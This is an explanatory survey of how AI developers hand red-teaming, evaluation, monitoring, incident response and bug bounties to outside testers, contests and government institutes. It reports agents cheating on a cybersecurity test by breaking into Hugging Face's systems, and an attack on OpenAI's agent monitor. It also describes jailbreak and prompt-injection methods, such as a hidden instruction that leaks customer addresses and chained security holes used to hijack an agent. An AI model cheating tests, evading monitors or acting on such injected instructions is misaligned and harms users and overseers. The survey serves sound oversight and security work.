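# Handing AI red-teaming, monitoring and incident response to volunteers, contractors and partner organisations

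## What is handed over, and to whom

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ staff to look for dangers in those models and also give part of the work to outsiders. They invite experts to attack a model before its release, pay strangers who report flaws, and let non-profit groups and government institutes run their own tests. Since the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also given a few outside evaluators access to their internal systems. The practice borrows from computer security, where companies have long hired outsiders to break into their networks, and to a lesser degree from financial auditing. It is newer than either and has few settled rules, and people in the field still use the terms for different kinds of work loosely.

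### Five kinds of work

Suppose a shop puts an AI agent on its website to deal with customers. An agent is a model that can take actions as well as write, and this one can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer types a cleverly worded message, and the agent replies with another customer's name and home address. Five kinds of safety work are relevant to this leak.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its flaws. Before the shop's agent goes live, a tester spends a week trying to make it reveal a customer's address. She claims to be the customer's wife, or hides an instruction in a return form. She then gives the shop a list of the tricks that worked. If none worked, the shop has learned little, because a more skilled tester may still succeed.

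An evaluation is a structured test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. For example, someone writes 500 requests for other people's data, runs them all against the agent and counts the disclosures. If the rate is 2 per cent, the shop can run the same requests on next month's version to see whether it has fallen. A red teamer's successful tricks make good items for such a test, so the two kinds of work often overlap. OpenAI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), separates red teaming, which stress-tests safeguards (the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help), from what it calls expert probing. For two of its 2025 releases, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it gave a panel of specialists a version of the model that refuses nothing. The specialists worked through their own biological scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the answers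 would help a novice. This is closer to evaluation than to red teaming, because the panel had no safeguards to get past.

An audit is a check of a developer's claims or practices against evidence and a stated standard, ending in an opinion. The shop claims in its privacy notice that the agent can read only the logged-in customer's record. An auditor examines the database permissions and the logs of earlier tests, and states whether that claim holds. People often call much more limited work an audit. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, published a correction after finding that many people thought it had audited OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It had run informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further, to bring out abilities that ordinary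 questions don't reveal), and it had no access to the final version that OpenAI released.

Monitoring is the ongoing observation of a system in training or use to detect misuse or misbehaviour. Once the shop's agent is live, a second program reads every conversation and flags any reply containing an address that does not belong to the person logged in, and an employee reviews the flagged replies. This work requires constant access to real conversations, which is a lot to give an outsider. Testing somebody else's monitor is easier to arrange. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour, and had found several new weaknesses. By the definitions above, that was red teaming.

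Incident response covers detecting, containing, reporting, investigating and repairing a failure. After an agent leaks a customer's address, somebody has to cut the agent off from the database, find out how many other customers it exposed, tell them, work out the cause and change the agent. Different people can take different steps. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood documented the incident, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, but containing the agents remained OpenAI's job.

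### The outsiders

Six kinds of outside people and organisations do this work. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though every row has exceptions.

| Outsider | Who pays | Who chooses them | What they usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Nobody, or their regular employer | Themselves, or the organisers of a testing event | The public product |
| Individual contractors | The developer | The developer | Versions from before release, sometimes without safeguards |
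| Bounty hunters | The developer, for each valid flaw | Themselves, within the rules of the offer | Mostly the public product |
| Non-profit evaluators | Donors, sometimes the developer | The developer | Versions from before release and some documents; in a few cases internal systems |
| Commercial evaluators | The developer or a government | Whoever pays | Much the same as non-profits |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute and the developer, by agreement | Versions from before release, sometimes details of the product's design |

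For GPT-4o, in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. They tested successive snapshots of the model from early March to late June, first through an internal tool and at the end through the iPhone app that customers would use. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop at which OpenAI's red-teaming lead, Lama Ahmad, described the company's Red Teaming Network for finding new risks. Other testers take part through bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay anyone eligible who reports a flaw within stated rules. No one selects these bounty hunters, and they earn nothing unless they find a flaw. Specialist firms such as Bugcrowd and HackerOne run these programmes.

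Payment is less straightforward for the evaluators. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in cash or free use of its models, whatever the result, but some decline. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of a model), which it also uses for its research and engineering. Anthropic directly funds the consulting firm Accenture's work, Tom's Guide reports, while the non-profits with which Anthropic was discussing similar pilots would use their own money.

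The two government institutes that appear most often are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, under its agreement, CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, learned how the system fitted together, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two security holes that it at first thought were useless to an attacker, then combined them with a method for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

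Governments also hand work to outside organisations. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale AI, a commercial firm, announced that it would develop tests with the US institute and run them for any developer that wanted them. It argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, slowly and at great cost. Scale was arguing for its own contract, although the cost it described is real.

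Outside evaluators went from testing by invitation to working inside developers' offices in about four years, but their access did not grow steadily. In 2022 and early 2023 OpenAI invited outside experts to attack early versions of GPT-4, and METR, then called ARC Evals, tested both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Access then seems to have shrunk. By May 2024, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, METR had apparently had no special access since those tests, and other evaluators had little. Governments then became involved, and OpenAI promised the US institute early access to its next model, as The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported. By July 2025 OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys developers on their safety practices, that both institutes and three private organisations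 had worked on validating its tests for key risks, and that outside assessors had received early and near-final versions of its o3 model. The incidents of summer 2026 led developers to give evaluators closer access. In October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for the company's own programme.

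### Tasks, judgements and decisions

A developer that brings in an outsider may be handing over a task, a judgement or a decision. In the earlier example of the shop's agent, the task is to run the 500 test requests and report that the agent gave away data in 2 per cent of cases. The judgement is whether 2 per cent is tolerable for an agent that can see addresses but not card numbers. The decision is whether to keep the agent off the website until the figure falls, and only someone with authority over the website can take it.

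In most existing arrangements, developers hand over tasks. The GPT-4o red teamers looked for failures, CAISI looked for security holes, and OpenAI decided what to do about the results. Some of these tasks leave outsiders a good deal of freedom. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended testing, in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim about what the model can do. Reaching such a claim takes skill, and others can dispute it, so these tasks also involve some judgement. Still, a finding that a model can plan laboratory work with viruses doesn't settle whether the developer's safeguards make the model safe enough to sell.

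Developers have also begun to hand some judgements to outsiders, mostly as second opinions. In its Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR (2025) reviewed that argument using drafts with and without the confidential passages, and went on to review parts of later reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a chapter that relies heavily on evidence the public cannot see, including a survey of how Anthropic's staff use its models. METR tried to mark where such evidence shaped its conclusions, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold the evidence from the public.

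A developer can ask outsiders for a second opinion without having to follow it. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI ran its own experiments to find out whether a malicious user could train the model to a dangerous level in biology or hacking. It asked outside assessors to criticise the method over several weeks. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments, but it also rejected some recommendations and published its reasons.

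Decisions have stayed with the developers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, who describes a cycle of tests and fixes that informs the developer before it chooses whether to release. In the early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude, METR had not even a formal expectation that its results would be considered. Its position at Anthropic in late 2026 is much stronger, since Anthropic cannot veto its findings on risks and incidents, though it can require narrow redactions. A damning report could make a release very awkward. But a power to publish is different from a power to stop, and no frontier developer appears to have given an outsider the second. (Regulators may hold such a power under the law, which is another matter from a developer handing it over.)

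### The reasons developers give, and the limits

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, lists three functions for outside assessment: confirming a developer's own results, testing its claims by different methods, and supplementing its staff.

One reason to use outsiders is that expertise is scarce. A company of machine-learning engineers may have nobody who knows which step in making a pathogen most people fail at, or who can tell real hacking ability from skill at puzzles. Some of the relevant knowledge is classified. Hiring specialists for the weeks before a release also costs less than keeping a large permanent team for every possible danger.

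Developers also want fresh approaches. Staff who designed a test share its blind spots, and OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation". The Forum gives examples of fairly ordinary problems that outsiders find just by repeating a developer's test, such as errors in the original code, scores that change when someone slightly rewords a question, and biased marking.

Credibility is another reason to use outsiders. At the Stanford workshop Rumman Chowdhury, who then led the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), accepts that it owes the public an account of its decisions but says that it cannot publish all the material behind them, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. So it shows the material to evaluators and has them publish evidence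 and conclusions. Outside pressure played a part too. OpenAI has linked its November programme to the voluntary accord that it and other companies signed at the White House in September 2026, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

These reasons call for different outsiders. A virologist who reports privately to the developer under a non-disclosure agreement supplies expertise but adds no credibility. To add credibility, an outsider must be free to publish unwelcome results, and it helps if someone other than the developer chose them, which is rarely the case. A developer that cites all three reasons for one contract is probably getting only one or two of the benefits.

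The Forum insists that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work and company governance. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, since it leaves them in charge, but there are also solid practical grounds for it. Internal teams know how a model was developed, and an outsider cannot match that knowledge in a few weeks. The gpt-oss experiments needed computing equipment and skills that few organisations outside the large developers have, so OpenAI asked for a review of its method instead of a repeat of the experiments. Few organisations can do rigorous outside work, and without common technical standards their results are hard to compare. A document review covers the safeguards as the developer designed them, at one date, and the running system may differ. The results of adversarial testing, the Forum's term for attempts to get round safeguards, depend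 heavily on the testers' skill, and even expert teams miss things. The Forum concedes that the most dangerous attacks may come to light only after release, when a far larger and more varied group of people starts probing the system.

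## External red teaming by experts, contractors and volunteers

OpenAI has invited outsiders to attack its models since 2022, when it launched the image generator DALL-E 2. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe how the company organises this work into campaigns, each aimed at one model or one kind of risk. They are writing about their own company, but they are fairly open about the drawbacks of its approach.

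### The steps of a campaign

A campaign begins with a threat model, a description of who might be harmed, how, and by whom or what. OpenAI's staff draft it because they have seen the early test results and have an idea of where the new model will improve on the last. For each area of testing, they try to ask "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For cybersecurity, they might ask whether the model makes it faster or cheaper to find and exploit a software vulnerability. The outside testers can expand or refine the threat model once they start.

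The threat model determines whom to recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI wanted people who knew the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the ways a model might seek power or act on its own. For DALL-E 3, a later image generator, experience with misleading images and bias mattered more. Microsoft recruits in a similar way. Victoria Westerhoff, the head of its AI red team, said at the Stanford workshop that her team brings in outside experts on particular types of harm, according to Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy.

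OpenAI then has to choose which version of the model to give testers, and each has drawbacks. An early version shows what the model can do without safeguards, but it is harder to use and often less helpful than the finished product, so testers may underrate it. Findings on an early version may also be out of date by the time anyone acts on them. A version with some safeguards shows which harmful requests still get through, but it may lack the monitoring and account bans that customers will face. Only the released product has all of these protections, but by then the public is using it too.

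The testers receive written instructions on what the model can do, which safeguards it has, which risks to concentrate on and how to record results. OpenAI keeps the instructions loose when it wants testers to explore and discover new risks, and specifies the threat and the format of the findings when it wants to check a known risk. Testers who connect to the model through code can run hundreds of prompts, while those who use the ordinary chat window come closer to what a customer would do. OpenAI has also built screens that show several answers to the same prompt side by side.

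For each finding, a tester logs the prompt and the answer (or the whole conversation), the category of harm, a severity rating such as low, medium or high, and how she arrived at that rating. OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the answer breaks it. If no policy applies, they either write one or change how they want the model to behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable.

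One finding from GPT-4o shows how the last steps work. Testers of its speech feature noticed that the model sometimes answered, unprompted, in an imitation of the user's own voice. This behaviour was unwanted and raised concerns about fraud. OpenAI added safeguards to restrict the model to a few preset voices and built a test that detects any departure from them.

OpenAI tries to turn findings into automated tests of this kind because red-teaming campaigns are slow and expensive, while a test can run again on every new version. For DALL-E 3, it used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts like the ones red teamers had written, then checked whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. These tests serve as the retest after a repair. The steps that Ahmad and colleagues list don't include inviting the original testers back to try to get around the repair. That seems to be a gap, since a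 repair that handles every recorded prompt may still fail against a person who adapts to it.

### How expert probing differs

In the 2024 paper, red teamers included scientists who examined whether OpenAI's o1 models could develop biological protocols. A year later, OpenAI classified such work separately, as expert probing.

The distinction affects nearly every step of a campaign. Safeguards need to be on for people attacking them and off for experts probing the model's knowledge. Attackers log the inputs that worked, while experts fill in a survey about how useful the answers were, and in particular whether the model gave concrete help with a difficult step or only a general summary. After a successful attack, the developer has something to repair. After a high score from the experts there may be nothing to repair, but the developer can use the score to judge how strong its safeguards need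 to be.

Attackers' and experts' results can also mislead in different ways. Attackers who find nothing may lack skill, whereas experts have to predict how much the model would help people who know far less than they do. A virologist reading a protocol may fill in a missing detail without noticing that it was missing. OpenAI asked its experts to compare how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. This made them consider the difference, but the scores are still experts' guesses about novices.

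### Government institutes as expert partners

OpenAI's work with the US and UK government institutes in 2025 shows what specialists can do with more access and time. OpenAI published the fullest account that September. CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent required knowledge of both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents, and its team included specialists in each. The team used ChatGPT Agent to help look for security holes and found two, which OpenAI fixed within one business day of receiving the report.

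In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began attacking the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. Its testers were looking for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal one works across many harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each.

OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models that refuse nothing, and the company's internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others separately, and it stopped its enforcement system from banning their accounts.

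UK AISI repeatedly attacked a prototype, and OpenAI strengthened it between attacks. The two teams met about once a week, through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing parts of the product's code, correcting how it enforced some policies and further training its classifiers (models that screen inputs and outputs). The same people who broke a safeguard also tested its replacement, unlike in the campaigns that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

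According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal jailbreak, and they set off many warnings while doing so. An ordinary user trying this would probably have lost their account before finishing.

Such findings are hard to translate into a level of risk. Real attackers can't read the monitor's reasoning or switch off account bans, so UK AISI could find flaws that most of them would miss. That helps more with repairing flaws than with estimating how likely an attack is.

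A repair time of one business day is impressive, but CAISI had reported holes in a product, which engineers can often close by changing code. A classifier that misses a whole style of request may need new training data. OpenAI gives no repair times for the UK reports. Most of the public information about this work comes from OpenAI, because UK AISI and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, announced the work but directed readers to the companies' posts for the details.

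### Volunteers and open competitions

At the other extreme, some organisers let anybody attack the models. In August 2023 a Generative Red Team Challenge took place at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. The organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, puts attendance at 2,244. They included 220 students whom one of the organisers had flown in from 18 states. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and four other companies supplied models.

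*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes and a list of 21 tasks, and that the winners each received a graphics card. Contestants succeeded by completing a task on the list, such as getting a model to claim it was a licensed therapist. The tasks covered misinformation, privacy and harm to society, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the summary of the organisers' final report. That report appeared the year after the contest, a long wait for a developer that wants to repair a model already in use.

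The organisers changed the format for 2024 and offered a single target, an open model called OLMo. They asked people to find flaws missing from its model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at the Georgetown think tank CSET, won the grand prize for the best single submission and describes the rules in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. Contestants had to show that the model fell short of its documentation, which took more than one embarrassing answer. The developer could respond to a valid report by correcting the document without changing the model.

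*To Err is AI*, a case study of the 2024 event, adds that the organisers gave the hackers little direction in the hope of getting unexpected findings. The organisers were also testing a procedure for reporting flaws in AI models, which includes a stage at which somebody rules on disputed reports. They adapted it from the one that software companies use for security holes, often paying the people who report them. Such procedures were rare among AI developers in 2024.

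Gray Swan, a security company founded by two Carnegie Mellon professors, ran a much larger competition in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), and over 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. The models acted as agents in 44 simulated settings, with pretend tools for tasks such as looking up medical records or making purchases. An attempt succeeded if it made an agent break a particular rule, for example by disclosing another patient's file. An automated judge scored each attempt, and staff at UK AISI ruled on appeals. Contestants didn't know which company's model they were attacking.

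OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers co-sponsored the event. In return, they received all the attacks, which they could use to test their next models (Gray Swan, 2025). Contestants beat every model in every setting, but the success rate ranged from about 1.5 per cent of chats for the strongest model to 6.5 per cent for the weakest. Seven of the 22 models remained anonymous even in the published results, at their developers' request, so the results for those seven couldn't help customers choose between products.

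Gray Swan has since made the contest a regular event. The next one focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. The standard for success was higher this time because, in most settings, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and give the user a final reply that showed no sign of it. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights, while CAISI and UK AISI received all the attacks.

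Further rounds followed in the first quarter of 2026 and then in April, June, July and August. By November Gray Swan was running a three-week contest against agents in the software that customers use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, but Reflection is one of the contest's sponsors.

### Whether crowds make models safer

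Supporters of open competitions argue that more people will try more varied attacks, that varied attacks will uncover more flaws, and that developers will then fix those flaws. Competitions make the public safer only if all three claims hold, and the evidence for each is mixed.

Rumman Chowdhury, who helped to organise the 2023 event, says in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* that public events capture a more diverse set of perspectives than the typical professional red team. This is plausible, and 220 students from 18 states surely tried things that a security engineer would not. But an open event attracts only people who hear about it and have the time. OpenAI's invited testers for GPT-4o came from 29 countries because OpenAI sought them out. A developer that wants Swahili speakers or midwives may do better to recruit them directly than to rely on an open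 event.

Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled contestants also had a disproportionate influence on competition results. They identified five families of near-identical attacks that worked across several models and settings, and in four of the five, every attack came from a single person. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, the top five contestants tied on 924 distinct successes each, probably because each had beaten every combination of model and task that counted. The organisers had to rank them by speed.

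An open contest may be most useful as a way to find rare talent, since nobody knew beforehand which five of the about 2,000 participants could each break everything. Gray Swan and UK AISI seem to have seen it partly that way, because they offered the top ten fast-tracked job interviews.

The link between variety and the number of flaws is harder to test, because a successful attack and a flaw are different things. Dziemian and colleagues plotted successes against attempts and got a nearly straight line for every model. At first sight, this means that the crowd was nowhere near running out of flaws. But they had removed only exact duplicates. One template, with a few words changed each time, produced 63 successes across 21 settings and nine models. A contestant who reuses a good trick will also produce a straight line, even if nobody finds anything new. (Estimating how many flaws the testers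 missed needs other methods.)

Dziemian and colleagues also reran a sample of the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the contest, worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A few dozen good attacks may therefore be more useful to a developer with a strong model than thousands of easy ones.

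Automated attackers may weaken the case for crowds further. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections and tested it on a replica of Gray Swan's contest. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, while human red teamers succeeded in only a small share. OpenAI ran the test itself, against a model several versions old, and people had written the scenarios and decided what counted as harm. Even so, people may no longer be the best attackers when somebody else has already defined the goal.

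CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* offers a better reason to keep holding contests, which is that people competing for money change their methods to suit each new defence, as real attackers do. A fixed set of test attacks doesn't adapt, so it soon makes a system look safer than it is. An automated attacker can adapt too, but OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so for now outsiders who want to measure how well a system resists adaptive attacks have to rely on people or weaker tools.

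The institutes' reports to OpenAI led to specific changes, and so did some findings from its invited testers, but it is less clear whether developers fix the flaws that competitions find. One type of attack was already common in the spring of 2025, when contestants used it against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models. Several developers sponsored both that contest and the next one, which Gray Swan held late in the year. In the later contest, the same type of attack had the highest success rate of all and was among the most effective against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so having a copy of the earlier attacks had evidently not been enough for developers to fix the weakness.

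OpenAI seems to have made progress since then. Help Net Security reports that GPT-Red found a version of this attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time, and that by July 2026 the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was below 10 per cent. OpenAI credits the improvement to training its models on GPT-Red's attacks. The contests may have helped draw attention to the problem, but there is no way to tell how much.

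Some of the flaws that red-teamers find can't be fully repaired. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new vulnerabilities in its downloadable model, gpt-oss. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, points out that by releasing the weights OpenAI had given up its ability to enforce safeguards or revoke access. If a contestant found a serious vulnerability, OpenAI could use the finding to improve its next model but could do nothing about the copies people had already downloaded.

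Weedon also asks who decides which risks deserve attention. The gpt-oss challenge asked for previously unreported flaws, but it was unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about or had dealt with. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this criticism further in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. After interviewing 26 people and observing three public events, they argue that such events give the public a say only over systems that companies have already built, not over what to build or what should count as harm.

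The competitions largely bear them out. The 2023 organisers wrote the 21 tasks. Gray Swan's team wrote the 44 scenarios of 2025, and developers helped to design the next set. The 2024 event gave people more freedom, but they still had to argue from a document that the model's developer had written. Organisers need fixed tasks to compare 22 models and decide who has won, but such tasks give a contestant who worries about, say, teenagers becoming dependent on a chatbot no way to enter that concern.

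Singh and colleagues also object that most AI red teaming consists of typing prompts into a finished model, whereas red teams in the military and in computer security often examine the organisation around a system, including who ignores warnings and which routines have become careless. This objection applies to invited experts as well, since no prompt will reveal that a company's safety team had too little time. Singh and colleagues do see value in the public events as education, because people learn how the models fail by making them fail. That may have been the main benefit of the 2023 event, with its 50-minute sessions.

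### Pay, secrecy and disturbing material

Most people who enter red-teaming contests earn little or nothing. Gray Swan divided $171,800 in prize money among 161 contestants in 2025, an average of about $1,070. More than nine in ten participants received nothing, and the top ten took almost a third of the money. The prizes came to less than $3 per successful attack. Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer, earned $10,000 in nearly a year by entering more than 1,000 challenges. He says in *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in Forbes' Bosnian edition, that he began for fun.

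Gray Swan uses the contestants' attacks to train two products it sells to companies: Shade, an automated attacker, and Cygnal, which blocks harmful requests and answers. Investors recently valued the firm at $200 million, according to Forbes. Contestants entered voluntarily, and some clearly enjoyed it. But they are supplying training data for products that may eventually replace them, and a prize for the fastest attacker doesn't pay them for that data.

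Developers agree pay with invited testers, so these testers at least know what they will earn. Ahmad and colleagues call for "fair compensation" but don't give a figure. Many testers also have research or business interests, and months of early access to a new model could give them an advantage over competitors. Ahmad and colleagues list this as an unresolved fairness problem.

In return, testers accept a good deal of secrecy. OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors, who do more formal work than most red teamers but see similar material. The contracts treat both their own terms and the assessor's findings as OpenAI's confidential information, and assessors may publish research only after OpenAI approves it in writing. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a jailbreak that becomes public before the developer has fixed it will help attackers, but the same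 terms would also cover a finding that was merely embarrassing.

Some testers also spend their days getting models to produce very unpleasant material and reading it, though how much they see depends on the assignment. Someone trying to trick an agent into issuing a refund will see little that is upsetting. The people who tested DALL-E 3 found ways to make it produce sexually explicit pictures and images of self-harm, and they had to look at the results to know that they had succeeded.

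Most of the evidence on how red teaming affects the people who do it comes from related jobs. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) notes that repeated exposure to racist, sexist and otherwise hateful content has harmed content moderators and online crowd workers. Anthropic has used crowd workers to provoke harmful answers from its models. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) also compares red teamers with emergency workers and police investigators. In such jobs, long exposure can lead to lasting psychological symptoms, changes in a person's beliefs and substance abuse. The paper acknowledges that there is little research on red teamers themselves.

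Red teaming could be more distressing than moderation because, while a moderator judges what somebody else has written, a red teamer has to think of the abuse, type it in, and keep prompting until the model produces it too. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) calls this work interactional labour. It cites red teamers' accounts of their daily work and studies in which people felt distress after harming others in virtual environments. It is unclear how well knowing that they are talking to a machine protects red teamers, but the studies of virtual harm suggest that it may not do so fully.

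The protections for red teamers are fairly basic. Ahmad and colleagues recommend access to mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, and they warn that the risk of harm is greater for people from marginalised groups, who may be reading abuse aimed at their own group. Anthropic has used questionnaires to measure its red teamers' well-being. Programs could also take over the repetitive attacks and sort the results, so that people see less of the worst material.

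Informed consent is difficult in exploratory work because nobody knows beforehand what the model will produce. A developer can at least tell testers which subjects they are likely to encounter, let them decline some, and allow them to stop without losing their pay. Volunteers in open contests are in a weaker position because they have no employer to provide counselling, many work alone at home, and contests that pay only for success give them a reason to continue when they would rather stop.

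## Bug bounties and the reporting of flaws

Red-teaming contests last a few weeks, but people also find flaws between contests. A bug bounty gives them somewhere to report those flaws and pays them for doing so. Software companies have run bounties for years, and AI developers have largely copied their rules, which suit security flaws in websites better than flaws in language models.

### From report to repair

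Suppose the shop with the customer agent now offers a bounty. It first publishes the scope, which lists the systems people may test and the flaws it will pay for. People may test the agent but not the warehouse software, and the shop pays for reports of leaked customer data but not of rude replies. The shop also states who is eligible (export controls may rule out people in some countries) and which methods it forbids.

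A hunter discovers that a message hidden in a return form makes the agent reveal another customer's address. She has to prove it, so she repeats the attack between two accounts of her own and sends the shop the exact steps. The shop's staff then triage the report, which means they check that the flaw is real and that nobody reported it earlier, and decide how urgent it is. If the flaw is real and new, the shop pays her according to its severity and repairs the agent. She may publish what she found after an agreed delay, which gives the shop time to finish the repair.

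Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build products with substantial AI in them. About 40 per cent paid for reports of flaws, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying, and 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting them. Among companies that supply models, only 8 per cent lacked a channel. But only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws anywhere in their policies.

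### Why model flaws fit the scheme badly

An attacker can usually exploit a conventional security hole repeatedly until an engineer corrects the code. For example, a customer might open somebody else's order by changing a number in the web address. A language model may answer the same prompt differently on each attempt, so an attack that worked for the bug hunter may fail when the company's staff try it. To account for this, OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers text that hijacks another user's agent only if the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026).

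Checking that a reported attack works at least half the time takes many runs. Suppose the staff run each attack ten times and accept it if it succeeds five times or more. An attack that works 30 per cent of the time will pass about 15 per cent of the time, and one that works exactly half the time will fail about 38 per cent of the time. A hundred runs would reject nearly all attacks that weak, but each run of an agent costs money, and an attack right at the threshold would still have a roughly even chance of passing.

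Repairs are also less final. A model trained to resist one wording of an attack may still fail against others, which makes it hard to decide which reports are duplicates. A developer that pays for every new wording may pay many times for one weakness, but if it rejects them all as duplicates, hunters have no reason to test its repairs. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes in its appendix that customers of an online model often can't tell which version they are using. After an update, neither side may be able to reproduce the flaw.

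Attacks that work on one developer's model often work on other developers' models too, but a report normally goes to a single company. Even telling all the affected developers doesn't guarantee a response. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier team that told several makers of commercial language software about an attack using invisible characters. The team heard little back, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

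The severity of a flaw causes the most argument. Software companies have a common scoring system for security holes, but Anthropic says that developers and governments have no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. A report in 2026 gave it a practical reason to want one. The report described a technique that got its Claude Fable 5 model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic spent two weeks reviewing the report with the government, Amazon and others, and concluded that the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to its strongest models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a low rating, but its comparison is a sensible test that outsiders with access to the report could repeat.

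Anthropic then published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). An assessor scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The total sets a minimum rating, which the assessor may raise. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the rating is 0 regardless of the other scores.

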